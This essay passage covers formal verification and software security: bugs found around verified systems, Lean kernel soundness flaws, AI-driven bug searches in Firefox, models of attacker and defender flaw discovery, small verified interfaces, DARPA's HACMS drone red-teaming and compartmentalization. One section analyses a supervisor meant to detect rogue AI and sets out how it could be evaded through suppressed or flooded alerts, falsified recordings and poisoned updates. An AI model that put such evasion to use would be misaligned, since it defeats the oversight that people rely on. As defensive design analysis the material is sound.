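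Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro are more optimistic. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that even a superintelligent AI can't do what is provably impossible, and propose hardware that runs only proof-carrying code. They compare its guarantees to the laws of physics. They are right that no attacker can prove a false theorem to a sound checker. But the theorem shows only that something is impossible in the model, and a superintelligent attacker is the one most likely to notice where the model and the chip differ. (Defenders could use equally capable AI to look for these differences first, which is a better reason for optimism.)

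What a proof assumes about hardware has to be tested on the hardware itself. Researchers tested the ARM model behind several of these proofs against real processors, and a manufacturer can test memory for Rowhammer before selling it. Such tests cover only some chips under some conditions, so they can't rule out a chip that fails when it gets too hot or when somebody disturbs its power supply. The town can reduce these risks with a locked cabinet and a temperature alarm. It also has to check that the valve closes when the controller sends the signal, because a proof about the controller doesn't cover faults in the valve, such as rust.

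## What has been found in verified and unverified code

If security proofs mostly fail because their assumptions are wrong, people who attack verified software should find few flaws in the proved code and more around it. Several researchers have now tested this, using the methods they would use on any other program.

### Bugs around three proved protocols

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. These are research systems that keep copies of the same data on several servers. Each has a machine-checked proof that its protocol keeps the copies consistent, which is hard to get right because any server can crash and any message can get lost. The researchers read the code, and also ran it while a tool duplicated messages and made disk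 operations fail. They found 16 bugs:

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | A line break inside a request to Verdi made the server run the rest as a second command |
| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out the same request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool could report success after the prover had crashed |
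| Proved protocols | 0 | |

The build tool stopped reading the prover's output after the first message, so it missed a second message reporting a crash. It would then approve any program, even one that asserted a contradiction.

The specification bug did no harm at the time, because IronFleet's code filtered out duplicate requests anyway. But when the researchers disabled the filter by changing seven lines, the code still passed verification. A tank controller can safely repeat "set the level to 40", but repeating "raise the level by 5" would raise it by 10. IronFleet's developers knew about the omission and didn't consider it a bug.

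The zero in the table depends a little on how one counts. One of Verdi's servers crashed when another had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, because a function from the proved code ran out of memory for its nested calls. Fonseca and colleagues attribute the crash to the software that runs the function, since the proof didn't cover memory use.

They attribute the proved parts' good record to redundancy. A mistake in proved code survives only if a mistake in the specification or the verifier happens to hide it. The connecting code has no such protection, but it is usually only a few hundred lines long. Tests aimed at the edges of the proof detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

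For comparison, the researchers read a year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems. They found 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing bug counts between the verified and unverified systems, because the unverified ones are much larger and have far more users. The reports describe 555 bugs in all, so perfect protocols would have prevented only about 2 percent of them. About 70 percent were in storage and management tools, which none of the three research projects had tried to verify.

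### An AI agent attacks a verified compression program

Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs to see which ones make it fail. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a fuzzing experiment from April 2026 on lean-zip, a compression program that ten AI agents had written and verified in Lean. If $C$ compresses a file and $D$ decompresses it, one of the main theorems is

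$$D(C(x)) = x \quad \text{for every } x \text{ smaller than 1 gigabyte}$$

The experimenter removed the theorems and documentation so that the attacking Claude agent wouldn't learn that the code was verified and give up early. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, completing 105,823,818 runs. It also wrote 48 files by hand, based on past attacks on zlib, the standard program of this kind.

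It found no memory flaws in the verified code, but two flaws elsewhere:

- The part that reads ZIP archives believed whatever size a file claimed for its contents. A tiny file that claimed to contain several exabytes made the program request that much memory and crash. Nobody had proved anything about this part.
- The Lean runtime, which supports every Lean program, added 24 to the requested size when it reserved memory. For a size close to $2^{64}$ the sum wrapped round, so the runtime reserved about 23 bytes and then read a whole file into them.

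The runtime flaw is the same type of error as those in the JBIG2 and Dolby decoders, and a 156-byte file was enough to trigger it.

The theorem probably explains less of the clean result than it seems to, because it covers files that lean-zip itself compressed, whereas an attacker sends files that no normal compressor would produce. The agent attributed the lack of memory errors to Lean's type system, which checks programs for many mistakes before they run. Fuzzing is also a limited test, because even an eight-byte input has about 18 quintillion possible values.

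### Errors in specifications and proofs

*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities in two cryptographic libraries, libcrux and hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code. One of these caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal because versions of the code for different processors used different byte orders. In another, a counter could overflow and reuse a value that must be used only once. The Wi-Fi attack also involved this kind of reuse.

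The other four were in the specifications and proofs. They were a wrong constant, a missing step in a calculation, a false proof about how the library turns data into bytes, and a wrong description of multiplication that invalidated the proofs about a faster version of the code. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) also shows that gaps in the tool that translates libcrux for the prover can let insecure code pass as verified.

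A week after the first version of *Verification Theatre* appeared, Cryspen, the company that makes libcrux, published a statement titled *The strengths and limits of formal verification*. In it, Bhargavan (2026) writes that nobody had found a bug in libcrux's verified code. He acknowledges two bugs in unverified parts, one of which he wrote himself, and stresses that the library is a pre-release whose documentation lists what Cryspen has proved. He doesn't mention Kobeissi, who revised his paper until June, so the statement may not be a reply to the four flaws in specifications and proofs.

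Both accounts could be true, because a specification can contain an error that the program doesn't, especially if no complete proof connects them. But users then have less assurance than they thought. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, and argues that a project should at least make clear what its proofs don't cover.

Bhargavan also gives a longer record for HACL\*, an older library that Firefox and Linux use. In nine years, its developers twice found mistakes in specifications. Most of the known problems were bugs in about 1,800 lines of handwritten connecting code, roughly 1 percent of a library that also has 135,000 lines of generated code.

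### A false theorem that passed two checkers

The Collatz conjecture is a famous claim that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a disproof written with AI assistance. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, an independently written checker.

The disproof was wrong. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction, including that a given program is secure. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the false proof exploited two unrelated mistakes. Lean's kernel skipped one part of certain definitions. Nanoda checked that part, but failed to check a name in one type of expression, and the false proof put such an expression in the part that Lean's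 kernel skipped. Nanoda's developers had already fixed their mistake, but the version that accepted the proof was a week old and lacked the fix.

A third checker, lean4lean, had the same mistake as the kernel because its programmer had copied the kernel's design for that part. Checkers that share a design can all fail together.

Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, a rival proof assistant to Lean, considers it an unnecessary burden to store the proofs that a second checker needs. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he says he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that the main one had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported such cases. An OpenAI researcher had used a security-focused AI to find several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and the independent checker nanoda caught them all.

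These mistakes cast little doubt on honest proofs, since nobody is likely to hit one by accident. They matter more when an attacker supplies the proof. Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, compares the July flaw to a supply-chain attack, because a malicious component could forge any safety property a project needs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, writes that he has not yet seen an AI agent exploit a flaw in Lean without being told to.

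Lean's developers responded by adding more checkers. One of them, con-leche, has a machine-checked proof that it never accepts a contradiction, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent. People used it in November to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) notes that con-leche still relies on Lean's compiler and runtime, where the lean-zip experiment found its most serious flaw. A second version in another programming language reduces this risk, because the same bug is unlikely to exist in both.

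Even a perfect kernel would not check everything a user sees. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, describes a bug in how Lean handles text, outside the kernel, that made Lean mark a nonsensical short proof of the theorem as correct.

### Searching Firefox with AI

Most software has no proofs, and AI models have recently searched some of it thoroughly for security bugs. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* describes two searches of the Firefox browser in 2026. The first used Claude Opus 4.6 and led to fixes for 22 security bugs in version 148. The second used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and led to fixes for 271 in version 150. In 2025, Mozilla would have treated a single such bug as an emergency.

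Mozilla nevertheless concludes that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can finally find them all, because the newer model found every category of flaw that human experts find and no flaw that an elite expert couldn't have found. Mozilla also doesn't expect future models to discover flaws that nobody can understand, because Firefox is divided into modules so that people can reason about its correctness.

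The first half of the claim is almost trivially true, since a program of finite length can contain only a finite number of mistakes. But the two searches don't yet support the second half. The later search found twelve times as many bugs as the earlier one, so the earlier one clearly missed most of them, and the later one may have missed many too.

Mozilla could estimate what remains by having two different models search the same version separately. If they find $n_1$ and $n_2$ flaws, with $m$ in common, the total is roughly

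$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

which is how biologists count fish in a lake. If each model found 200 flaws and 150 were the same, the total would be about 267. The two models together would have found 250, leaving about 17. The estimate is too low if the models tend to miss the same flaws, which is likely if they learned from similar data. The two actual searches can't be used this way, because Mozilla had already fixed the first 22 bugs.

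Mozilla cautions in a footnote that if AI writes more of the code, programs may become too complicated for people to understand, and the difficulty of finding flaws may grow at least as fast as models' ability to find them. Mozilla therefore considers it essential to keep browsers and operating systems understandable.

### Nine reasons to expect flaws

Böhme holds the opposing view, that people must assume exploitable flaws exist in any sufficiently large system. He gives nine reasons, most of them illustrated by real failures. These are the first eight:

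| Reason | Illustration |
|---|---|
| Nobody knows every property that matters | Google's tool for cropping images on Android left the cropped part in the file, which researchers noticed five years later |
| It is hard to define a property exactly | A list of forbidden operations leaves out others that an attacker can use instead |
| Assumptions can be false | Researchers identified nine assumptions behind two designs with security proofs, and built an attack on each |
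| Models leave out lower levels | A memory error in the most widely used program for SHA-3, a highly regarded cryptographic method, let attackers run their own code |
| Tests cover only some inputs | Years of fuzzing missed a one-line division by zero in Suricata, a program that detects network attacks |
| Some questions have no general answer | By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide an interesting property of behaviour for every program |
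| Every check relies on something unchecked | Linux's checker for small programs that run inside its kernel has had bugs of its own |
| Other people have other priorities | Turning off one optimisation could have stopped half of the known real attacks on Chrome, but it makes browsers faster |

The ninth reason is incentives, which often favour insecurity because companies don't pay for all the harm that a breach causes.

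These are good reasons to doubt anyone who says a large system has no flaws. They don't show that every large system has flaws, because a system could be flawless without anyone being able to know it. Rice's theorem has the same limit as Cohen's result on viruses.

So Böhme's reasons don't contradict Mozilla's claim that defects are finite, but they count against the claim that defenders can find them all. A better AI model helps a lot with the fifth reason. It helps less with the first, because someone who checked only whether the cropping tool worked as designed might have seen nothing wrong. Defenders also have to consider what the design should have been.

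### How many flaws only the attacker knows

The earlier example of two equally skilled sides, who each find any given flaw nine times out of ten, can be made general. If a program has $N$ flaws, each side independently finds any one of them with probability $p$, and the defender repairs everything he finds, the attacker is left with an average of

$$N\,p\,(1-p)$$

of them. For a program with 100 flaws, this gives:

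| $p$ | Flaws only the attacker found | Flaws nobody found | Chance the attacker has at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 81 | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 25 | 25 | over 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 1 | over 99.9% |
| 0.99 | about 1 | 0.01 | 63% |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | about 10% |

Better tools for both sides help the attacker at first, because the number of flaws that the attacker finds and the defender misses rises until each side finds half of all the flaws. After that, better tools help the defender. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe reached a similar conclusion in 2019. According to the summary in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025), they found that more investment by both sides tends to favour attackers when investment is low and defenders when it is high. The result relies on the same two premises, that an attacker can use any flaw the defender missed and that a fixed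 system has a finite number of flaws.

The table also shows how demanding Mozilla's goal is. If a defender and an attacker each find 99 percent of 100 flaws, the attacker probably has one that the defender missed. To reduce that chance to about 1 percent, each side would have to find 99.99 percent. Starting with fewer flaws is often easier. With $N = 1$, a search with a 99 percent chance of finding the flaw leaves the attacker only a 1 percent chance.

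### Unequal search

If an attacker finds a fraction $a$ of $N$ flaws and the defender finds a fraction $d$, the attacker knows of $N a (1-d)$ flaws that the defender has missed. When both find most of the flaws, this number depends almost entirely on how many the defender misses. With 100 flaws and both fractions at 0.9, it is 9. Raising the attacker's fraction to 1 increases it only to 10, while raising the defender's to 0.99 reduces it to 0.9.

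Several attackers together can also be as effective as one very good attacker. If ten attackers each independently find half the flaws, together they find 99.9 percent of them. A vendor with many enemies should therefore plan as if $a$ were 1.

Some flaws are harder to find than others, but the model doesn't account for this. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) points out that logic bugs, in which software breaks the unstated rules for how it should work, rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. The forged logins in ruby-saml, for example, didn't crash anything.

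Suppose that 90 of the 100 flaws are memory errors, which each side finds with probability 0.99, and 10 are logic bugs, which each side finds with probability 0.5. On average, the attacker then finds 0.9 memory errors and 2.5 logic bugs that the defender misses. Logic bugs are a tenth of all the flaws but almost three quarters of those only the attacker finds, and better fuzzing would barely reduce their number.

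### New code and slow patching

The number of flaws in a program stays constant only while the program is unchanged. Suppose every monthly release adds ten new flaws, and the attacker and defender each independently find 90 percent of them. The attacker then finds an average of $10 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.9$ flaws a month that the defender misses, for as long as the releases continue. Each version has finitely many flaws, but new releases keep adding more, which fits Lohn's observation that people discover vulnerabilities as if there were infinitely many.

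Repairs can also add flaws, as Murphy and Stone note. If one repair in ten introduced a new flaw, fixing Firefox's 271 flaws would create about 27 more, fixing those would create about 3, and the process would end after roughly 301 repairs. New features are a bigger problem because nothing makes their number shrink. To eliminate its flaws, a vendor has to add code more slowly or search each addition much more thoroughly before release.

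Slow patching breaks the assumption that finding a flaw removes it. A published repair shows attackers what was wrong, so on a computer without the repair, they can use the flaws that either side found:

$$N\,[1-(1-p)^2]$$

With 100 flaws and $p = 0.9$, attackers have 99 usable flaws on the unpatched computer and 9 on the patched one. At $p = 0.99$, these numbers become about 100 and 1. Better search therefore protects people who install patches promptly and leaves everyone else worse off.

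Murphy and Stone cite a UK government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. Businesses without one have often been safe because attackers lacked the time to target them, but Murphy and Stone expect AI to remove that protection by making attacks require little effort. Even if Mozilla found the last flaw in Firefox, a small company that never updates its software would benefit little.

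### Proofs for 123 ordinary libraries

For the property it covers, a proof leaves the defender with no missed flaws ($d = 1$), which no search can do. Until recently, proofs were too expensive for most software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the libraries were already part of OSS-Fuzz, Google's programme for fuzzing open-source software.

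In OSS-Fuzz, each library has small test programs that pass an input to some of its functions. The verification project turned these programs into specifications automatically, so nobody had to write a new specification for each library. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that 239 of these programs exit normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check, on every input smaller than 64 megabytes. The proofs assume a model of Linux and of a RISC-V processor, a type much less common than Intel's or Arm's.

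The property "it never crashes" is stronger than it sounds. It also rules out arbitrary code injection into these test programs, for the same reason as in the service that adds positive numbers.

They leave out several things that matter to users:

- A function that the test programs never call may still have memory errors.
- An application may call the library in ways that the tests don't, or from several threads at once.
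- An image decoder that always displays the wrong picture satisfies the specification.
- The proofs are about the compiled RISC-V files, so a version compiled for another processor could behave differently.

Verifying compiled code removes the need to trust the compiler. It also makes the proofs very long, although only the checker has to read them. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, puts them at about 180 million lines, or roughly 600,000 for a program of 18,000 instructions.

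According to OpenNET, the attempt to prove the libraries correct also led Claude to find and prepare fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a widely used XML parser. This makes the lean-zip result somewhat less impressive, because a night of fuzzing can find nothing even when there are bugs that only a proof attempt would expose. Users of other processors also benefit from the fixes, even though the theorems don't apply to their machines.

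Some of these gaps may close quickly. Claude also proved that Linux's version of zlib follows the published standard for the format, which is a much stronger property than not crashing. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a similar proof, also produced with AI models and human guidance, for a complete program on the x86 processors that most servers use. The proof covers everything the program does as a Linux process, including the standard library code compiled into it.

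## Keeping the interface small enough to verify

The makers of a tank controller can use hardly any large libraries, rather than trying to prove things about them. They can work out the minimum information the controller needs from outside, give that information a fixed format, and verify all the code that handles it.

NCSC's *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, issued in 2026 with agencies from six other countries, recommends that industrial sites use simple formats and filters that let through only messages known to be good. Waterfall Security's *Groundbreaking OT Security Guidance* gives the example of an outside system that tells a factory how hot to heat a drum. The system could send the temperature as 352 °C or as 73 percent of the permitted range, and the second format cannot express a dangerous temperature.

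The town could do the same by redefining its commands so that 0 means a level of 30 percent and 100 means 90 percent. A thief with the operator's key could then waste water, but couldn't order a level that floods the street. This is one of the few defences that help against false content as well as malformed input. But Waterfall Security admits that most operators have to use whatever format their suppliers chose.

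### What fits in three bytes

Suppose each command is exactly three bytes long, with one byte for the target level and two for the number of minutes to wait before applying it. A fixed length means there is no length field, and so no room for errors like the one in the Dolby decoder. (The signature is much longer, but a separate verified program can check it first.)

A three-byte message has $2^{24}$, or about 16.8 million, possible values. A manufacturer who can run 10,000 tests a second can try all of them on the actual controller in 28 minutes. A 1,500-byte network packet has $2^{12{,}000}$ possible values, a number with 3,613 digits, so testing could cover only a negligible fraction of them.

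However, the 28-minute test covers only one message, sent to a controller in one state. The controller also stores its current target, the next target and the minutes remaining, which together have about 670 million possible combinations.

| What the manufacturer tests | Number of tests | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every message, in one state | 16.8 million | 28 minutes |
| Every sequence of two messages, from one state | 281 trillion | 890 years |
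| Every message, in every state | 11 quadrillion | 35,000 years |
| The same, for a controller without the delay feature | 25,856 | 3 seconds |

Testing every message in every state is far more useful than testing pairs of messages, because if no single message can move the controller from an acceptable state to an unacceptable one, no sequence of any length can either. The manufacturer has to count all the memory that affects the controller's behaviour as part of its state, and it is easy to forget some. Removing the delay leaves a one-byte message and 101 states, so a complete test takes seconds.

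A proof could cover the delay too. It could even cover 1,500-byte packets, and would be easy if the controller only copied them. Verification gets harder as the code does more different things in response to a message, and a small format helps mostly by limiting how many there are.

### Bringing a file into a protected network

Suppose the town's control room needs the regional water company's weekly demand forecast, which arrives as a spreadsheet. Spreadsheets can contain formulas, images and small programs, so opening one in the control room would expose a lot of code to untrusted input.

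Glasswall's *Boost your Hardsec deployments with turbocharged, zero-trust CDR file protection* sums up the NCSC's pattern for importing data as "transform and verify". For the forecast, it could work like this:

1. A computer outside the control room receives the spreadsheet and ends the connection with the sender.
2. Software on that computer extracts the seven daily figures and writes them as a list of fixed length.
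3. A one-way link carries the list towards the control room.
4. A simple circuit checks that the list contains exactly seven numbers in the permitted range, and discards anything else.
5. Software in the control room puts the figures into a new spreadsheet.

A protocol break ends one connection and starts a new one. Nexor's *Secure Delivery of a Payload* calls the receiving computer the "catcher" and the one that sends the contents onwards the "thrower". The sender's packets never reach the control room, so tricks with packet headers can affect only the catcher.

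The converting software is complicated, and an attacker may well take it over. The design allows for this, because the attacker can still get only a list of seven numbers past the circuit. The circuit is typically on an FPGA, a chip whose wiring the manufacturer can configure for one task. It needs no program in memory that crafted input could redirect, so an attacker has little from which to build a weird machine. The FPGA's configuration still needs protection, because anyone who can change it can change the check.

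A one-way link, or data diode, might be an optical fibre with a light source at one end and only a detector at the other. Its benefit depends on which way it points. An outward link can carry the tank's readings to the town's website, and nobody can use it to send anything in. An inward link delivers malicious files as well as harmless ones, though malware that gets in can't use that link to report back or receive answers.

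The NCSC does not accept a data diode followed by software that makes the content safe on the trusted side, because an attacker can exploit that software. It expects hardware to check the structure of untrusted content first. It also warns against installing two diodes in opposite directions with ordinary software handling the traffic, because the result is an expensive two-way connection.

Everfox's *Implementing the UK National Cyber Security Centre Principles for Cross Domain Solutions* (2024) describes a commercial product that extracts, checks and rebuilds content in this way, and promises output "completely free from malicious content". The product can keep that promise for hidden code, but not for false figures. If the attacker makes the converter halve Saturday's forecast, the circuit will pass the false figure. The water company can prevent this by signing the seven figures in the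 simple format itself, so that the control room can check the signature at the end.

The NCSC revised its approach in May 2026. Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* reports that new patterns will gradually replace the original import pattern. The new guidance still describes a pipeline of functions that builds confidence in data as it moves, but NCSC's *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) rejects the idea that a single appliance between two networks can eliminate the risk.

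### DARPA's drones

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested small verified interfaces on whole vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. Under the rules described in *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), a "Red Team" of professional penetration testers got the source code and all the design documents but no physical access, and everyone assumed that the hardware worked correctly.

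Before the researchers changed anything, the Red Team took over a hobby quadcopter in flight and crashed its operator's computer. The other aircraft was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the Red Team broke into it within an hour through configuration and memory problems in third-party components.

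The researchers then rebuilt much of the software:

| Part | What they did |
|---|---|
| Quadcopter's flight control | Rewrote it in Ivory, a language that rules out memory errors |
| Quadcopter's radio commands | Proved that it drops every malformed or unauthenticated message |
| Mission computer on both aircraft | Used seL4 to separate critical code from a Linux system |
| Camera software on both aircraft | Left most of it unverified, inside Linux |
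| Little Bird's flight computer | Rewrote the parts that outsiders could reach, but kept an unverified commercial operating system |

DARPA's *HACMS* reports that about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code were rewritten. The Red Team spent six weeks attacking the result by radio and failed to get in.

In the next round, the researchers gave the Red Team administrator access to the Linux system on board, as if it had already broken into the camera software. During one test flight, the team used that access to attack the quadcopter and destroyed the camera application, but everything the aircraft needed to fly kept working. In a later demonstration, attackers crashed the whole Linux system, and the operator restarted it by radio within seconds.

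seL4 kept the Linux system away from the rest of the computer's memory, but some data still had to get across. The quadcopter's camera software looked for objects of a chosen colour and drew a rectangle around each one. Those rectangles were the only data that the other software accepted from Linux, so the attackers could run any program they liked there and still send nothing else.

A narrow interface can still pass false data. The Little Bird helicopter had a mode in which it circled whatever point its camera was aimed at, so an attacker who controlled the camera could steer it off course. The engineers added a geofence, a verified check that compares the helicopter's position and speed with a permitted area and makes it circle inside that area if it is about to leave. In the final trials, neither an infected USB device nor a camera with malware already installed could make Little Bird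 leave the area. An attacker who also spoofed GPS might have succeeded, because the geofence depends on accurate position data.

The Red Team's final report found the aircraft resilient against "most forms of attack", with no memory corruption or failure of isolation in the verified components it assessed. DARPA says nobody has hacked the system since, including at a public challenge at the DEF CON hacker conference. It also presents a test with two pilots on board as a sign of its confidence, but the test was less risky than it sounds because a safety pilot on Little Bird could override the autonomous system.

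These are good results, especially because the same kind of team had broken into the original versions so easily. But a hostile government could spend much longer than six weeks, and the rules excluded some serious attacks, such as jamming the radio link, which anyone can do. The designers also treated every command from an authorised user as legitimate, including a command to crash, so a stolen identity would have been enough to bring the drone down. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (Amorim, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) adds a monitor that watches the drone while it runs, to address attackers who have compromised both the ground station and some of the drone's software.

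### A supervisor that sees only alerts

A drone can drop almost every message it receives, but some systems exist to read whatever strangers send. In an online discussion in 2022, two people considered a system that would inspect network traffic for signs of a rogue AI and then physically disable the computers involved. One of them suspected that anything complicated enough for this job would be hackable. The other replied that complexity matters less than what an attacker can control, and proposed this design:

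1. Several exposed machines share the work of inspecting traffic, and drop whatever exceeds their capacity.
2. A central supervisor receives alerts from them over a local network. It has no connection to the outside.
3. An exposed machine can't compose its own alert. It fills in a few fields, such as an address and a reason, on a small separate device, which then sends an encrypted message in a fixed format.
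4. Each machine also sends a regular signal, perhaps 100 times a second, so the supervisor notices if one crashes.
5. A person reviews every alert, together with a recording of the suspicious traffic, before the system acts.

The exposed machines have to parse arbitrary traffic, so the design assumes that an attacker may take one over. The interface to the supervisor is kept small enough that engineers can test or prove that the supervisor handles every possible alert safely. If they succeed, an attacker who takes over an exposed machine can't use it to take over the supervisor.

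The attacker can still do quite a lot with that machine:

- He can raise a false alert against an innocent person's address.
- He can suppress true alerts while the regular signal continues as normal.
- He can send so many false alerts that the reviewers miss a real one from another machine.
- He can falsify the recording, because the machine he controls made it.

The recording also exposes the reviewer's computer to attack, because it contains arbitrary traffic with no fixed format, which that computer has to parse. An attacker could aim an exploit at the computer and raise an alert to make sure somebody opens the file. A separate recorder would prevent him from falsifying the traffic, but reviewers would still need an isolated machine to view the recording.

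The harm from a false alert depends on the response it triggers. If the system sends an engineer to look, the harm is small, but the proposal under discussion might have involved something closer to a missile. Its defender agreed that a reviewer might fail to recognise a false alert. He also pointed out that suppressing an alert has the same effect as the detector failing to recognise a rogue AI. If the detector already misses many rogue AIs, attackers may not need to hack it.

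The other participant objected that the detector would have to keep improving as AI changed, and saw four possibilities. An imprecise detector shuts down everyone's computers if it reacts quickly and misses the rogue AI if it reacts slowly. A precise detector that never changes requires somebody to have solved a very hard problem permanently, without testing the solution on the newest systems. A precise detector that changes needs updates, and an attacker can target the people who write them.

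The objection is right about detection, but the design limits what a malicious update can achieve. Only the exposed machines need frequent updates, and the supervisor already treats them as potentially hostile. If the supervisor and the alert format stay fixed, a malicious update gives the attacker the same powers he would get by breaking into an exposed machine. But it can give him those powers over all the exposed machines at once, and he could then silence every alert. The town would have to update the machines in stages, or use detectors from suppliers that don't share an update channel.

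### What the method costs

Klein and colleagues estimated in 2017 that verifying seL4 cost about five times as much as good ordinary engineering. AI has since made proofs much cheaper, so the extra cost matters less now.

Verified programs also tend to be somewhat slower. In figures Fisher and colleagues collected, seL4 took 227 processor cycles to deliver a message, compared with 206 for a similar unverified kernel, and a verified web browser had 24 percent overhead. But a verified checker for browser code was faster than Google's own. Fisher and colleagues explain that programmers usually gain speed by adding special cases, each of which needs more proof, so researchers stop when the program is fast enough.

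Lost function is harder to recover. The quadcopter had only about 80 percent of its original ability to follow a GPS route after its first rebuild. The imported forecast arrives without formulas or comments. A sender on a one-way link gets no confirmation, so it has to repeat important messages without knowing whether they arrived.

The 2026 blog post *Smaller, Provable, and on Hardware You Own and Operate* quotes the security engineer Dino Dai Zovi, who argues that if AI makes vulnerabilities 10 to 100 times easier to exploit, unnecessary attack surface becomes a proportionally greater liability. The exact ratio is debatable, but the liability surely does grow for anyone who patches slowly. The post adds that owners must also be able to prove that the small program they chose is the one running, since an attacker could replace it with a lookalike.

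### Which tasks are small enough

| Task | What has to come in | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling a tank | A target level and sensor readings | Yes |
| Signing updates | A 32-byte hash | Yes |
| Metering water use | Almost nothing, since readings go out | Yes |
| Browsing the web | Pages and programs from anyone | No |
| Negotiating a contract | Any offer or argument the other side thinks of | Only if price is the sole issue |
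| Watching for new kinds of attack | Whatever attackers do next | Only behind the detector |

Metering fits best, because a diode that only lets data out can carry the readings. The NCSC notes that a site under attack may be able to keep such a link running while it cuts its other connections. But a meter with no incoming link can't receive new prices or clock corrections, so somebody has to visit it or apply the prices elsewhere.

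A signing device can keep its key safe even when an attacker controls the computer it is attached to. *Smaller, Provable, and on Hardware You Own and Operate* gives the example of Apple's Secure Enclave, a separate processor from which even a Mac's administrator can't extract a key. But the administrator can still ask it to sign something. If a device receives only the hash of an update, it can't tell whether the update is malicious, so even a perfectly verified device will sign a malicious one. To judge the update, the device would need to read it, which would require a larger interface.

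The interface for web browsing can't be kept small, because people want to see pages that nobody has written yet, in formats that keep gaining features. The interface for negotiation is easier to keep small. If the town only needs the cheapest pump that meets a published standard, it can run an auction in which each bidder submits one number. But the town then can't learn from the bids that a slightly more expensive pump would last twice as long.

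An interface that accepts only one number from strangers can still be insecure if the system relies on that number completely, as Mango Markets relied on the price of its token.

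## Dividing a system into isolated parts

The operator in the town's control room may have to browse the web and read strangers' email, both of which require interfaces too large to verify. The other main reply to the pessimistic view is to assume that attackers will sometimes take over the program that handles such input, and to try to ensure that they gain little.

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the underlying idea in 1975. Since nobody knew how to build a system without flaws, they offered principles for limiting the harm flaws cause. One principle, least privilege, is that every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. A mistake then does less damage, and anyone investigating the misuse of a privilege has fewer programs to check.

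Compartmentalization applies this principle by dividing a system into isolated parts. The control room's computer might have four:

| Part | What it needs | What an attacker gains by taking it over |
|---|---|---|
| Web browser | A connection to the internet | Whatever the operator does on the web |
| Email program | The mailbox | The town's correspondence |
| History viewer | Permission to read old sensor readings | The readings |
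| Command program | The key that signs `SET` commands | The valve |

If all four programs run with the same privileges, a flaw in any of them can let an attacker control the valve. Isolating them properly limits this risk to flaws in the command program.

Most software isn't divided like this. Lefeuvre, Dautenhahn and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: Software Compartmentalization*, examined 1,520 widely installed programs for Debian Linux and found fewer than 56 that were. Programmers had nearly always drawn the boundaries by hand, and rarely made more than two or three parts. Dividing a program has sometimes worked very well. In the login program OpenSSH, for example, isolation contained flaws that could otherwise have let attackers run their own code with full privileges.

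### Processes and browser sandboxes

The oldest way to isolate programs is to run each as a separate process. The operating system gives every process its own memory, and the processor enforces this using page tables, which list the memory each process may use. A sandboxed process also can't open files or use devices directly. It has to send a request to a more privileged process.

Browsers rely heavily on isolation. *Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) describes how Chrome came to give each website its own process on desktop computers. Previously, pages from different sites could share a process, so a malicious page that took over the process could read the other pages' data. Spectre attacks could read that data without exploiting any flaw in the browser. Google estimated that the change increased memory use by about 10 to 13 percent, according to Chrome Unboxed.

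An attacker now usually needs one flaw to take over the process that displays his page and another to escape from it. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* lists several escapes that AI models found in 2026. In one, a page's process could send a wallpaper image to the privileged process, which would decode it, so an attacker who also knew of a flaw in an image decoder could have escaped.

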